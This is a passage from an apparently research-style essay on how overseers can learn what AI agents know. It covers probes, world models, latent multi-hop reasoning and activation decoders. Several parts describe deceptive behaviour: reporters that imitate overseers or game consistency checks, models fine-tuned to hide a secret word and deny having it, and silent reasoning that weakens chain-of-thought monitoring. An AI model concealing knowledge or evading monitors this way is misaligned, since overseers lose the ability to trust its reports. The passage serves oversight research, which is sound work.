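An agent that answers well in training may have gained new knowledge, learned to report knowledge it already had, or learned to imitate its overseers. To tell these apart, experimenters need cases where they know the truth and the overseers would be wrong. If overseers judge the river by its appearance, for example, the experimenters could release visible oil in some runs and a colorless solvent in others, and give the agent a sensor that detects both.

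| What is in the river | Agent that knows the river's condition | Agent that imitates overseers | Agent that always guesses "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Oil | Polluted | Polluted | Clean |
| Solvent | Polluted | Clean | Clean |

If the agent turns out to know the river's condition, the experimenters can test whether it knew before the question training. They take a copy saved before that training, keep it fixed, and train only a small reporter on its internal state. If the reporter answers correctly about the solvent, the copy probably had the knowledge already. If only training the whole agent works, the training may have built the knowledge, or translating the internal state into answers may have been too complicated for a small reporter to learn. Building knowledge should usually take more examples than exposing it, but Christiano and colleagues expect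 that a complicated translation could also take many, so the number of examples needed is weak evidence at best.

Christiano and colleagues describe another test for cases where nobody knows the truth. Suppose the SmartVault keeps accessing one location in its computer's memory, which can corrupt the camera through a mechanism that people don't understand. The predictor gives a 49% chance that this leads to tampering and, independently, a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People would put both chances at 1%, so they would consider the two explanations equally likely when they see a safe diamond. A human simulator would therefore report tampering in about 25% of cases and a successful defense in another 25%, but almost never both, whereas independent events with those frequencies would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator's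 answers wouldn't show this pattern. However, a reporter might learn to pass whatever consistency checks its overseers use, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this would be easier than honest translation.

As a precaution, they recommend training many different reporters and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. This helps if at least one reporter translates the predictor's knowledge honestly. But reporters attached to the same predictor share its gaps, so overseers can't rely on any of them to warn of damage to something the predictor doesn't represent.

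## What trained networks keep and discard

The theorems establish only which facts an agent could leave out. Researchers have looked inside particular networks trained on board games, taxi routes and household tasks to see which facts they contain.

### How a probe can mislead

To build a probe, researchers run a network on many examples, record its activations at some point in the computation, and label each example with the fact they are looking for. They train the probe on some examples and test it on the rest. If it predicts the labels well, the activations carry information about the fact.

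A probe's score means little unless it is compared with guessing. In the tank example, a probe that always output "clean" after 20 steps would be right 58% of the time.

A probe can also miss information that a network contains. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. A nonlinear probe could recover the board position, but a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network records whether each piece belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes can read the board in those terms. The earlier linear probes failed because researchers had trained them to classify pieces as black or white.

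Even a good score doesn't show that the network uses the information. Researchers test this by changing the activations and checking whether the behavior changes. In Othello-GPT, editing the represented board changed the moves the network predicted. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a similar test on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Researchers had found a pattern of activations that appeared when a text or picture referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held this pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

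An overseer also can't assume that an agent acts on what it reports about the state of the world. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested language-model agents that run commands on files. It found that an agent that acts without reasoning first can report a file's status correctly and still issue an unsafe command.

### A task that separates the levels

The network Othello-GPT learned the state of the Othello board without direct training on it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. But a player needs to know the board to tell which moves are legal, and Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) pointed out in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* that most of the board can even be worked out from the list of legal moves. Othello therefore can't show whether a network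 also keeps facts that its task doesn't require.

Li and colleagues designed a task that can. An agent moves left or right along a row of containers that hold objects, and it can grab an object or put one down. It reads a description of the current state and the goal, which is two to six actions away. In one example, the agent has to move a beer to the next container and end up holding a key and a letter. The full state includes the containers' names, such as "Basket B". The names don't affect what happens, so even model-irrelevance, the strictest kind of abstraction, can drop them, but it has to keep the location of every object. An abstraction that preserves only action values can drop most of the locations, but has to keep what is nearby, what the agent is holding and which containers it still has to visit. An abstraction that preserves only the best action can keep just the next object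 to handle and its direction.

The researchers tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Pythia, all language models with downloadable weights, and a small network trained from scratch. With two worked examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached the goal in 3% of cases. After fine-tuning, meaning further training, on 10,000 solved examples, it reached the goal in 88%. The probes read the activations at the end of the text, from which the model chooses its next action. Li and colleagues converted each probe's score x into a recovery rate,

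max(x − β, 0) / (1 − β) × 100%,

where β is the score from random guessing. If guessing scores 0.2 and the probe scores 0.6, the recovery rate is 50%. The table gives the rates for this Llama 2 model.

| Fact | Loosest abstraction that needs it | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container names | None (full state only) | 21% | 18% |
| Where each object is | Model-irrelevance | 4% | 8% |
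| Where each object should end up | Model-irrelevance | 11% | 11% |
| Agent's position | Q*-irrelevance | 17% | 98% |
| Objects the agent is holding | Q*-irrelevance | 32% | 29% |
| Objects in the nearby container | Q*-irrelevance | 44% | 91% |
| Containers still to visit | Q*-irrelevance | 0% | 59% |
| Next object to handle | π*-irrelevance | 12% | 80% |
| Direction of that object | π*-irrelevance | 18% | 92% |

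Fine-tuning typically raised the recovery of several goal-related facts by about 40 to 70 points across the models, but it raised the recovery of container names and the objects' current locations by less than 5 points in nearly every case. The pattern was the same in a version with rooms on a grid. This is close to what the theory of abstraction would predict for an agent with a single kind of task.

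The objects in the agent's hands are an exception. The probe recovered them only 29% of the time, even though an agent needs to know what it is holding to put it down, and 97% of the fine-tuned model's actions were legal. The information must have been available in some form that the probe missed, perhaps in the earlier text.

Li and colleagues also changed the task so that the colors of objects, which had been irrelevant, mattered. The agent sometimes had to paint an object a different color from its current one. They probed for facts of the form "this nearby object is not red". Recovery was 0% in a model fine-tuned on the original task and 38% in one fine-tuned on the painting task. Recovery of the colors themselves stayed below 2% in both. So the network learned to record which colors an object was not, which is what it needed to choose a new color. An overseer who wants to know the object's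 color would have to work it out by elimination from facts that the network records only some of the time.

### Information in another part of the network

An overseer may still be able to learn where something is by asking, despite the low rates for object locations. A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, keeps a separate set of activations for every word it has processed and can use all of them when it produces the next word. When Li and colleagues probed the activations at the places where the text mentions an object, they recovered its location about 96% of the time. For container names, the figure was 100%.

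The fine-tuned model therefore still stored the locations but didn't copy them all to the point where it chose its next action. Fine-tuning hadn't removed them from that point, since recovery there was only 4% beforehand. If an overseer adds the question "Where is the key?" to the text, the model can look back at the mention of the key while it answers. The answer may therefore be stored even when a probe at the decision point doesn't find it.

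Looking back at an early mention of an object can't reveal that the object moved later, because each activation in these models depends only on the words up to that point. The 96% is probably so high partly because most objects stay where they were. Looking back also doesn't help with something the text never mentioned, such as a river left out of the description.

Newer work on fine-tuned planners has also found gaps between what a network contains and what its actions reveal. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model to stack blocks and to deliver packages by air. The model produced valid plans almost every time. Probes detected almost perfectly whether the hand was empty, but were much less accurate at identifying which block was on which. Some of that difference may arise because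 the probes' training examples were more evenly balanced for the empty hand.

Emami and colleagues also checked whether each model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. A model fine-tuned on the shortest plans did this in 9% of cases with blocks and 4% with packages, while one fine-tuned on random sequences of valid actions did it in about 80% of both. Yet a probe could separate valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in either model. The information was present in the model trained on the shortest plans, but that model gave almost no probability to any action except the one it was going to take. An overseer who wanted to know which other actions were available would learn much more from the probe than from the action probabilities.

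However, the model trained on random actions never reached the goal when given six blocks instead of the three to five it had trained on, whereas the model trained on the shortest plans reached it 59% of the time. Adding pointless moves to the training examples also doesn't always make a network's representation more general. When Li and colleagues did this, goal-related facts became harder to recover and other facts became no easier to recover. Their examples still led to a goal, which may be why the extra moves didn't help.

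### Good routes from an incoherent map

A network may lack a consistent model of how the world works even when a probe reliably finds a fact in it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Some were trained on the shortest routes between two points, some on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and some on random walks.

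Vafa and colleagues first explain why predicting legal moves is a weak test. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

Their compression test is stricter. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both, because the same directions are possible from there. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The last column of the table shows how often the model still produced a valid route when 10% of turns were replaced.

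| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The probe shows that the activations contain the taxi's location. The compression scores show that the model's predictions also depend on the route taken, because it allows different turns at the same intersection after different routes. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the routes produced by the model trained on random wandering, it included streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. An overseer could learn the taxi's location from such a model, but couldn't trust it about which streets the taxi can take from there.

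The models trained on efficient routes did worst, which suggests that a network trained on purposeful behavior learns less about the parts of the world that the behavior doesn't require. The model trained on random wandering also had far more data than the others, but it had the same number of parameters as the one trained on traffic, so model size doesn't explain the difference between those two. The results were similar for Othello. A model trained on championship games did poorly on the compression test and failed as soon as the researchers interfered with its moves, while one trained on synthetic games did well on both.

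*Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) found another gap between how a model acts and what it reports. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the moves of real chess games and asked it to write out the board. They then played four random moves that were legal on the board it had written and checked whether those moves were also legal on the real board. On average, they were legal about 60% of the time for the shortest games and 1.5% for the longest, which were cut off at 50 moves. The model's own next move was still almost always legal. The researchers note that letting the model reason first could change the result substantially.

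### Planning with a model built for reward

MuZero, an agent that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, plans with a world model that it learns for that purpose. It turns an observation into an internal state z₀. For each action a it considers, the model predicts the next internal state and a reward u, and estimates a policy p and a value v:

(z_{k+1}, u_k) = g(z_k, a_k) and (p_k, v_k) = f(z_k).

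Training compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with targets from real play and from search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the internal states have no targets. So z₁ doesn't have to resemble the next board position, as long as the three predictions are right.

Grimm and colleagues connected this design to value equivalence. They proved that, under a mild assumption, minimizing a version of MuZero's training loss also makes its model accurate about the value of the policy that generated its data. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how accurate the model becomes in practice by training 80 agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft or play the video game Breakout. The models predicted the rewards of the agents' own behavior almost perfectly for a step or two, but the errors grew steadily over the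 next five to ten steps.

The errors were larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take. In two of the three tasks, models from early in training also inaccurately evaluated the better policies the same agents learned later. He and colleagues then removed the learned policy that normally guides the search, so the agent had to plan with its model alone. Planning failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, although the same search worked with a correct model of the environment. They concluded that the learned policy normally keeps the search close to actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

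Overseers often want to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but MuZero's model is least reliable about plans that the agent wouldn't choose. The model also predicts only rewards, values and policies, so an overseer can learn about anything else from it only if its internal states happen to contain that information.

Other agents learn their models by predicting what they will observe, like the tank controller with a camera on the river. The best known are the Dreamer agents, which train their policies entirely on experience simulated by such a model. He et al. suggest that predicting observations may help a model generalize when data is scarce, but they didn't test this.

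These models devote capacity to details that don't matter for the task, which is useful to an overseer, but their training doesn't reward including anything the camera can't show, such as a colorless solvent. Training may also put little weight on small things. In a 64-by-64-pixel image, a dead fish covering ten pixels makes up about 0.2% of the area, so a model that leaves it out loses very little accuracy.

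Developers of language-model agents now face the same choice. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a growing line of work in which agents are first trained to predict how their environment will respond, and then to succeed at tasks. The first stage can reward predictions that are close in meaning to what happens. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that a model trained this way described household scenes accurately in general terms but left out the numbers that identify individual items. Such a prediction wouldn't specify which of three mugs in a kitchen will end up in the sink.

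*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a different reward that ignores the resemblance between the predicted and the real state. It depends only on how the prediction would affect a fixed policy π:

reward = −|log π(a | predicted state) − log π(a | real state)|,

where a is the action that was actually taken next. The highest possible reward is zero. If the policy is equally likely to pump whether the river is clean or polluted, a prediction that wrongly describes the river as clean still gets the highest reward. This makes MuZero's weakness easy to overlook, because the false prediction is in fluent English and an overseer can read it.

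### What pretraining adds

The main reply is that language models learn most of what they know not from their own decisions but from first being trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, any distinction that improves these predictions is worth learning. Telling the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge helps a model continue a sentence about either, even if none of its decisions ever depends on the difference. Researchers found millions of other features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for transport infrastructure that responded to ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

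People often write about side effects and distant consequences, so this training rewards knowledge of exactly what a narrow agent would ignore, such as what a polluted river does to fish and which laws might apply. For this kind of general knowledge, the objection to free readouts is much weaker than it is for MuZero.

It is still strong for particular facts, such as how often a controller has pumped today, because an agent can get those only from its instructions, its observations or its record of its actions.

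Developers also train language models further, increasingly with reinforcement learning, and this could in principle make the models lose knowledge that doesn't earn reward. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the model's earlier abilities. They argue that a model can usually solve a new task in many ways, and that reinforcement learning favors solutions close to what the model already does because it learns from the model's own attempts. Imitation can move the model much further from its original behavior. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning across several models and tasks.

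*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changes only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. This is consistent with little forgetting but doesn't prove it, since changing a small share of several billion parameters can have large effects. The other two comparisons measure forgetting by performance on other tasks, which is only indirect evidence of what a model could tell an overseer.

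*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) includes a more direct test. In this small, preliminary experiment, a language-model agent had to act in a world with a hidden state and wasn't allowed to write out its reasoning. Probes found part of the hidden state in the model before any training on the task, and about as much after reinforcement learning. The agent never learned to keep a running count, which would have improved its results, and it earned between 27% and 53% of the best possible reward in its three training runs. A tank controller might likewise fail to count its pumpings, even if overseers rewarded it for knowing the total.

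An agent may also fail to use relevant information it has seen. Engländer, Althammer and Sherborne (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, hid complete solutions in the environments where language-model agents were working. In more than 90% of attempts at one set of tasks, the agents read documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but they used the command in fewer than 7%. How often agents used such discoveries depended partly on the range of tasks in their training. Even under the best combination of conditions, the agents ignored the solution in most attempts. So if an agent doesn't act on something, an overseer can't conclude that the agent never saw it.

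### Agents with compact memories

Language-model agents usually keep a full record of their task in the text they read before each action. This helps overseers, because the agent can look back at anything it has observed. But processing the full record takes a lot of computation, and a long task can produce more text than the model can read. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, November 2026) investigates which information an agent can do without.

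They kept the agent fixed, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and replaced its record with a short memory. After each step, a program φ updates the memory s from its previous contents, the latest observation o and the last action a:

s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1}).

The agent then reads only the memory and its instructions. A language model wrote and revised candidate programs, and the researchers selected those that used less text without reducing the agent's success rate by more than a tenth.

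The tests covered six kinds of household tasks and four kinds of science tasks, all in simulated worlds described in text. The table shows average figures per step for five of them. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Task | Tokens, full record | Tokens, compact memory | Success, full record | Success, compact memory | What the memory keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 281 | 82 | 100% | 96% | Agent's location, target, destination, held object, places searched, stage of task |
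| Heat and move an object | 555 | 172 | 74% | 85% | Target and its location, its condition, container state, stage of task |
| Classify living things | 395 | 169 | 50% | 44% | Names, locations, contents of flower pots, a few facts and milestones |
| Move two objects | 430 | 402 | 90% | 86% | Last 40 steps |
| Experiment with forces | 394 | 412 | 42% | 75% | Last 40 steps |

Success rates on individual tasks varied widely between runs. On the forces task, the agent with the full record scored from 42% to 92%. Over three runs of all ten tasks, the compact memories gave a success rate 1.7 points higher than the full record, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They cut the amount of text by up to 71%. In two kinds of tasks, the search found nothing better than a list of recent steps.

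Because the memory is an ordinary program, anyone can read its code to see what it drops. When the agent is looking for an object to move, the program records that it has searched a drawer but not what else was in the drawer. Once the agent finds the object, the program deletes the list of places left to search. In the heating task, it records the temperature only of objects that match the target, so if the agent heated something else by mistake, the temperature record would not include it.

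These omissions follow from how Chittepu and colleagues scored the programs. Each token lowered a program's score by 0.0005, on a scale where succeeding every time was worth 1. A 20-token note about side effects would therefore have to raise the success rate by one percentage point to be worth keeping. The memories they found contained little that the programs didn't need. When the researchers hid one group of fields at a time, success fell significantly for seven of the eight groups, by as much as 36 points.

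The compact memory can also change what the agent does. Chittepu and colleagues require only that it succeed about as often, which is looser than requiring it to act in the same way. If J is the success rate and B is the total difference between the two agents' action probabilities over a task, they prove that

J(full record) − J(compact memory) ≤ B.

Similar behavior guarantees similar success, but an agent can succeed just as often while behaving very differently. It might search more cupboards or leave more of them open, and its memory would still count as adequate.

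An agent with such a memory keeps the general knowledge from its pretraining. It can explain why an open fridge is a problem, but if its program doesn't track fridge doors, it has to go back and look to find out whether it left one open. Developers can avoid much of this loss by saving the full record outside the agent and giving it back when an overseer asks a question. This takes little extra computation because the agent reads the long record only for the occasional question, not before every action. The record won't contain anything the agent never observed, and finding the answer in it may take more reasoning than the task itself did.

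## Answers that language models must work out

Pretraining and a good record can give a language model every fact it needs to answer an overseer's question, but the model may still be unable to answer straight away. Researchers have measured this problem by teaching models new facts, checking that the models learned them, and then asking questions whose answers follow from those facts.

### Facts that work in one direction

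If the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, then Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models draw this sort of conclusion. The researchers invented facts about fictional celebrities, wrote 30 paraphrases of each, and trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the sentences. When the sentences put the description before the name, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the sentences put the name first, the model, when given the description, assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name. Larger models, more facts, and examples of other facts written in both orders made no difference.

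The same gap appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When the researchers gave it the names of those parents and asked for their famous children, it succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten tries per question. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing personal information, which could explain part of the difference, but models without such training also did much better in one direction than in the other.

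A model can easily reverse a statement that appears in its prompt, so the models didn't lack the logic. But when the fact is stored in the network's parameters, the model can retrieve it only in the direction it learned, much as a phone book sorted by name is little use to someone who has only the number. An overseer could still have got the answer from GPT-4 by asking for the mother of one celebrity after another until Mary Lee Pfeiffer came up.

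Developers can choose in which directions a model can easily recall facts. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), researchers compared Llama, which learns to predict the next word, with GLM, which learns to fill gaps in a text. On one reversed task GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%, and a different way of fine-tuning Llama raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which doubles the amount of text to process. Their models did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues point out that most facts come up rarely even among trillions of words, so a model may see many of them in only one order.

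### Combining two facts

Many of an overseer's questions require a model to combine facts. Researchers study the simplest case with two-hop questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The model has to identify the performer as John Lennon and his spouse as Yoko Ono. Early models often failed such questions even when they could recall both facts, unless they could first write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Their correct answers were hard to interpret, because a model's training data may have included a text that mentions Yoko Ono alongside the song. In tests by Yang and colleagues in 2024, results varied widely by subject.

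Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out memorized answers by inventing the facts. In one of their 693 examples, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the examples, they trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on both the separate facts and the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For the other 243, they taught only the separate facts and kept the combined question for the test. All four models recalled the separate facts. The models also did well on the combined questions when they could first write a sentence that mentioned the linking person, such as Hay, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

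The order in which a transformer's layers store facts can't explain a score at chance. The layers run in a fixed sequence, so if those that store Hay's birthplace come before those that store Russ's marriage, the model retrieves the name of Russ's spouse too late to look up where Hay was born. But facts stored at random would be in the right order half the time, which would put the score above chance. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into early layers and the second into later ones, and the models still failed.

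The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also had some success when one fact was real. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. Llama 3 recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, compared with the roughly 65% it would have answered if it had always combined the facts it could recall.

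Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a network to produce the name Hay as output, in a form that it can't use as the input for another lookup. Once the model writes the name down, it can read the name as input. The models in these experiments had the information they needed, and they could often answer after writing down that one name.

### Reasoning without visible steps

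Newer models can do much more of this without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (radon, because he died at 86). The facts are real, but few texts would mention them together. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, reached up to 60% and 34%. Greenblatt had to use a workaround to stop Gemini from reasoning in writing, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores. Every model scored near chance on four-hop questions.

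Some of the remaining difficulty seems to come from recalling the facts rather than chaining them together. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

The ability to work out an answer appears late in training and mostly in large models. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained many models and asked them for people's years of birth. When the answer required one fact, every model scored at least 99.1%. When it required two, most models did little better than guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion words and parts of words, reached about 50%. These transformers lost most of their advantage when the researchers added a few paragraphs of unrelated text.

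The largest models of late 2026 can work out answers that take far more than combining two facts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

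In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better silently, without written steps, if pretraining has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a network's design also improve silent reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between predicting text well and reasoning silently. Developers want better text prediction for its own sake, so silent reasoning will probably keep improving even if nobody aims for it.

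This makes derivable answers easier to derive, but the model still doesn't store them. A model that knows Tesla's age at death and the periodic table doesn't need to store a separate fact linking Tesla to radon, because it can make the connection when someone asks. Greenblatt found evidence that models derive answers this way by having them count from 1 to 300 before answering. The numbers carry no information about the problem, but they give the network more steps of computation.

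| Model | Question | Correct without counting | Correct after counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two-hop | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three-hop | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Two-hop | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Three-hop | 5% | 7% |

If the models had stored the answers in a form they could read out directly, the counting should have made little difference. It may have helped them find the separate facts, combine them, or both, but in each case they worked out the answer after they were asked.

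A tank controller built on a current language model might likewise read in its log that it has pumped five times and immediately say that the river has about a 17% chance of still being clean. But it could have pumped all five times without working out that figure. Until someone asks, the figure may not exist anywhere in the controller's activations, in which case even a perfect probe wouldn't find it.

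The overseer gets a faster answer but loses evidence about where it came from. When a model has to write "Hay" to reach "Showing", its text shows a step toward the answer. When it can skip that step, an overseer who reads the text can't tell whether the model already had the answer or worked it out just then. This also weakens the common practice of having one AI monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected.

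### Decoders that answer questions about activations

If a model's text reveals less, overseers can try to get answers from its activations instead. A probe can detect one fact at a time. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) built a decoder that is closer to the reporter in the SmartVault example, which answers any question an overseer asks. The decoder is a copy of the language model under study. It takes a set of activations and a question as input, and replies in ordinary language.

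Pan and colleagues gave the original model an instruction followed by an unrelated message, such as "Be a pirate. What color is the sky?", and recorded its activations. They then trained the decoder to use these activations to answer questions about the model's behavior, such as what its goal was. Another AI wrote the instructions and the correct answers for the 16,732 training examples.

The decoder could have answered just by recovering the words of the instruction from the activations, so Pan and colleagues often gave it only the activations for the message about the sky. These still contain traces of the instruction, because a transformer uses earlier words when it processes later ones.

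The decoder could then answer questions about subjects it found in the activations. For example, given the activations for a text about LeBron James, it answered that the sport was basketball. On such questions it beat linear probes by 32 percentage points. It also identified hidden instructions about 11 points more accurately than GPT-4 did from reading the user's message and the model's reply. In one case the hidden instruction was to pretend to be Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The model's reply, a sentence about a codebreaker, would suit Alan Turing equally well. The decoder, given only the activations for the user's message, answered that the model's most famous discovery was information theory.

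Other researchers have since trained decoders called activation oracles on a wider mix of tasks, which includes answering questions about hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after a given activation. The oracles became more accurate with larger and more varied training data. Researchers then tested them on models that had acquired a secret or a harmful tendency through fine-tuning. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method in three of four tests, although they had trained only on activations from before the fine-tuning.

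### Models with secrets

To check whether a method can recover hidden knowledge, researchers need a model whose secret they know. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 such models, each made by fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model from Google to play Taboo. Each learned to give hints about one secret word, such as "smile", without saying it or confirming a correct guess. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints.

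One of the methods Cywiński and colleagues tested, the logit lens, applies the last step of the network's computation to activations from partway through the network, which shows what word those activations would produce. Another, the sparse autoencoder, splits the activations into recognizable features, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers made ten attempts on each model with each method. The table shows how often at least one attempt found the word.

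| Method | Secret word found |
|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 0% |
| Use prompts that another AI designed to get the word out | 17.5% |
| Play three rounds, then start the model's reply with words like "My secret word is" | 70% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | 55% |
| Have another language model guess from the hints | 95% |

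The logit lens does very little computation of its own, so when "smile" appears in its output, the model was almost certainly representing the word. A model's denial that it has an answer is therefore poor evidence that it lacks one. But the most successful method didn't use the model's internals.

Later tests added two models, one with a secret instruction and one with information about the user's gender. Both denied having this information when asked. In two of the three settings, the best methods again used only text, for instance by writing the start of the model's reply. In the third, methods that examined the model's activations did better.

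In each of these testbeds, the secret is decision-relevant by design. The model can't give good hints for "smile", for example, without representing something close to the word. The free-readout argument is strongest in such cases. The results support its first two premises but show that the third can fail if the model has learned to conceal what it knows. The testbeds can't show whether an overseer could recover something like the condition of the river. To test that, researchers would have to show a model a fact that none of its later behavior depends on, such as the name of the person who chose the secret word, and see whether any method could recover it.

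### Whether the decoder reads or computes

A decoder's correct answer doesn't prove that the model under study had the answer. Pan and colleagues' decoder is a copy of Llama 3, so it already contains the fact that LeBron James plays basketball. If the activations merely identify James, the decoder can supply the sport. The researchers also fed the activations into the decoder's first layer to give it as many steps as possible to process them. That is a sensible way to get accurate answers, but it also makes it easier for the decoder to work out things that the original model never did.

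The Activation Oracles paper acknowledges the same problem. In its example, a model has detected several things about a user that together suggest the user is Irish, but hasn't inferred this. An oracle that has learned to predict where users come from might make the inference instead. At worst, the oracle might just make a plausible guess.

It matters which system worked out the answer if overseers want to know what the model believed when it acted, for instance to decide whether it ignored a danger or never noticed it, but not if they only want to know where the user comes from. Several control experiments could help determine which system it was.

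The simplest check is to give the same question to a system that has only the text. In the Taboo tests, a language model found the secret word from the hints in 95% of cases, so a decoder that reads activations taken from the hints might just be guessing the word from them. Taking the activations earlier reduces this problem. In one demonstration, an activation oracle was given only the activation at the marker that opens the model's reply, before the model had written any of it.

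Another control is to use a decoder that lacks a fact it would need to work out the answer. Balesni and colleagues' invented characters would work well for this. Suppose the model under study has learned that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing, and the decoder comes from a copy that learned neither fact. The experimenters record the model's activations while it reads a question about where Russ's spouse was born, then give them to the decoder. If the decoder names Showing, the city must have been in the activations. If only a decoder that has learned where Hay was born can name the city, the activations probably contained Hay, and the decoder worked out the city from that. Such an experiment seems feasible, because the activation oracles succeeded with models that were fine-tuned after the oracles had been trained.

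Experimenters can also give the decoder less computing power. A linear probe has little capacity to infer from scattered clues that someone is Irish, so if it finds the answer, the model had probably already combined the clues. If the probe failed, that would be only weak evidence that the model hadn't combined them, as with the early linear probes of Othello-GPT.

None of these controls shows that the model uses what the decoder finds. Showing that requires an intervention, like editing the board in Othello-GPT. Pan and colleagues did something similar by adjusting a model until their decoder gave a chosen answer about it. In one case, the chosen answer was that the model wanted to promote veganism, and the adjusted model suggested a mushroom burger when asked for help with a dish. This shows that the decoder's answers are connected to whatever drives the model's behavior, but not that the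 model was using the same information before the adjustment.

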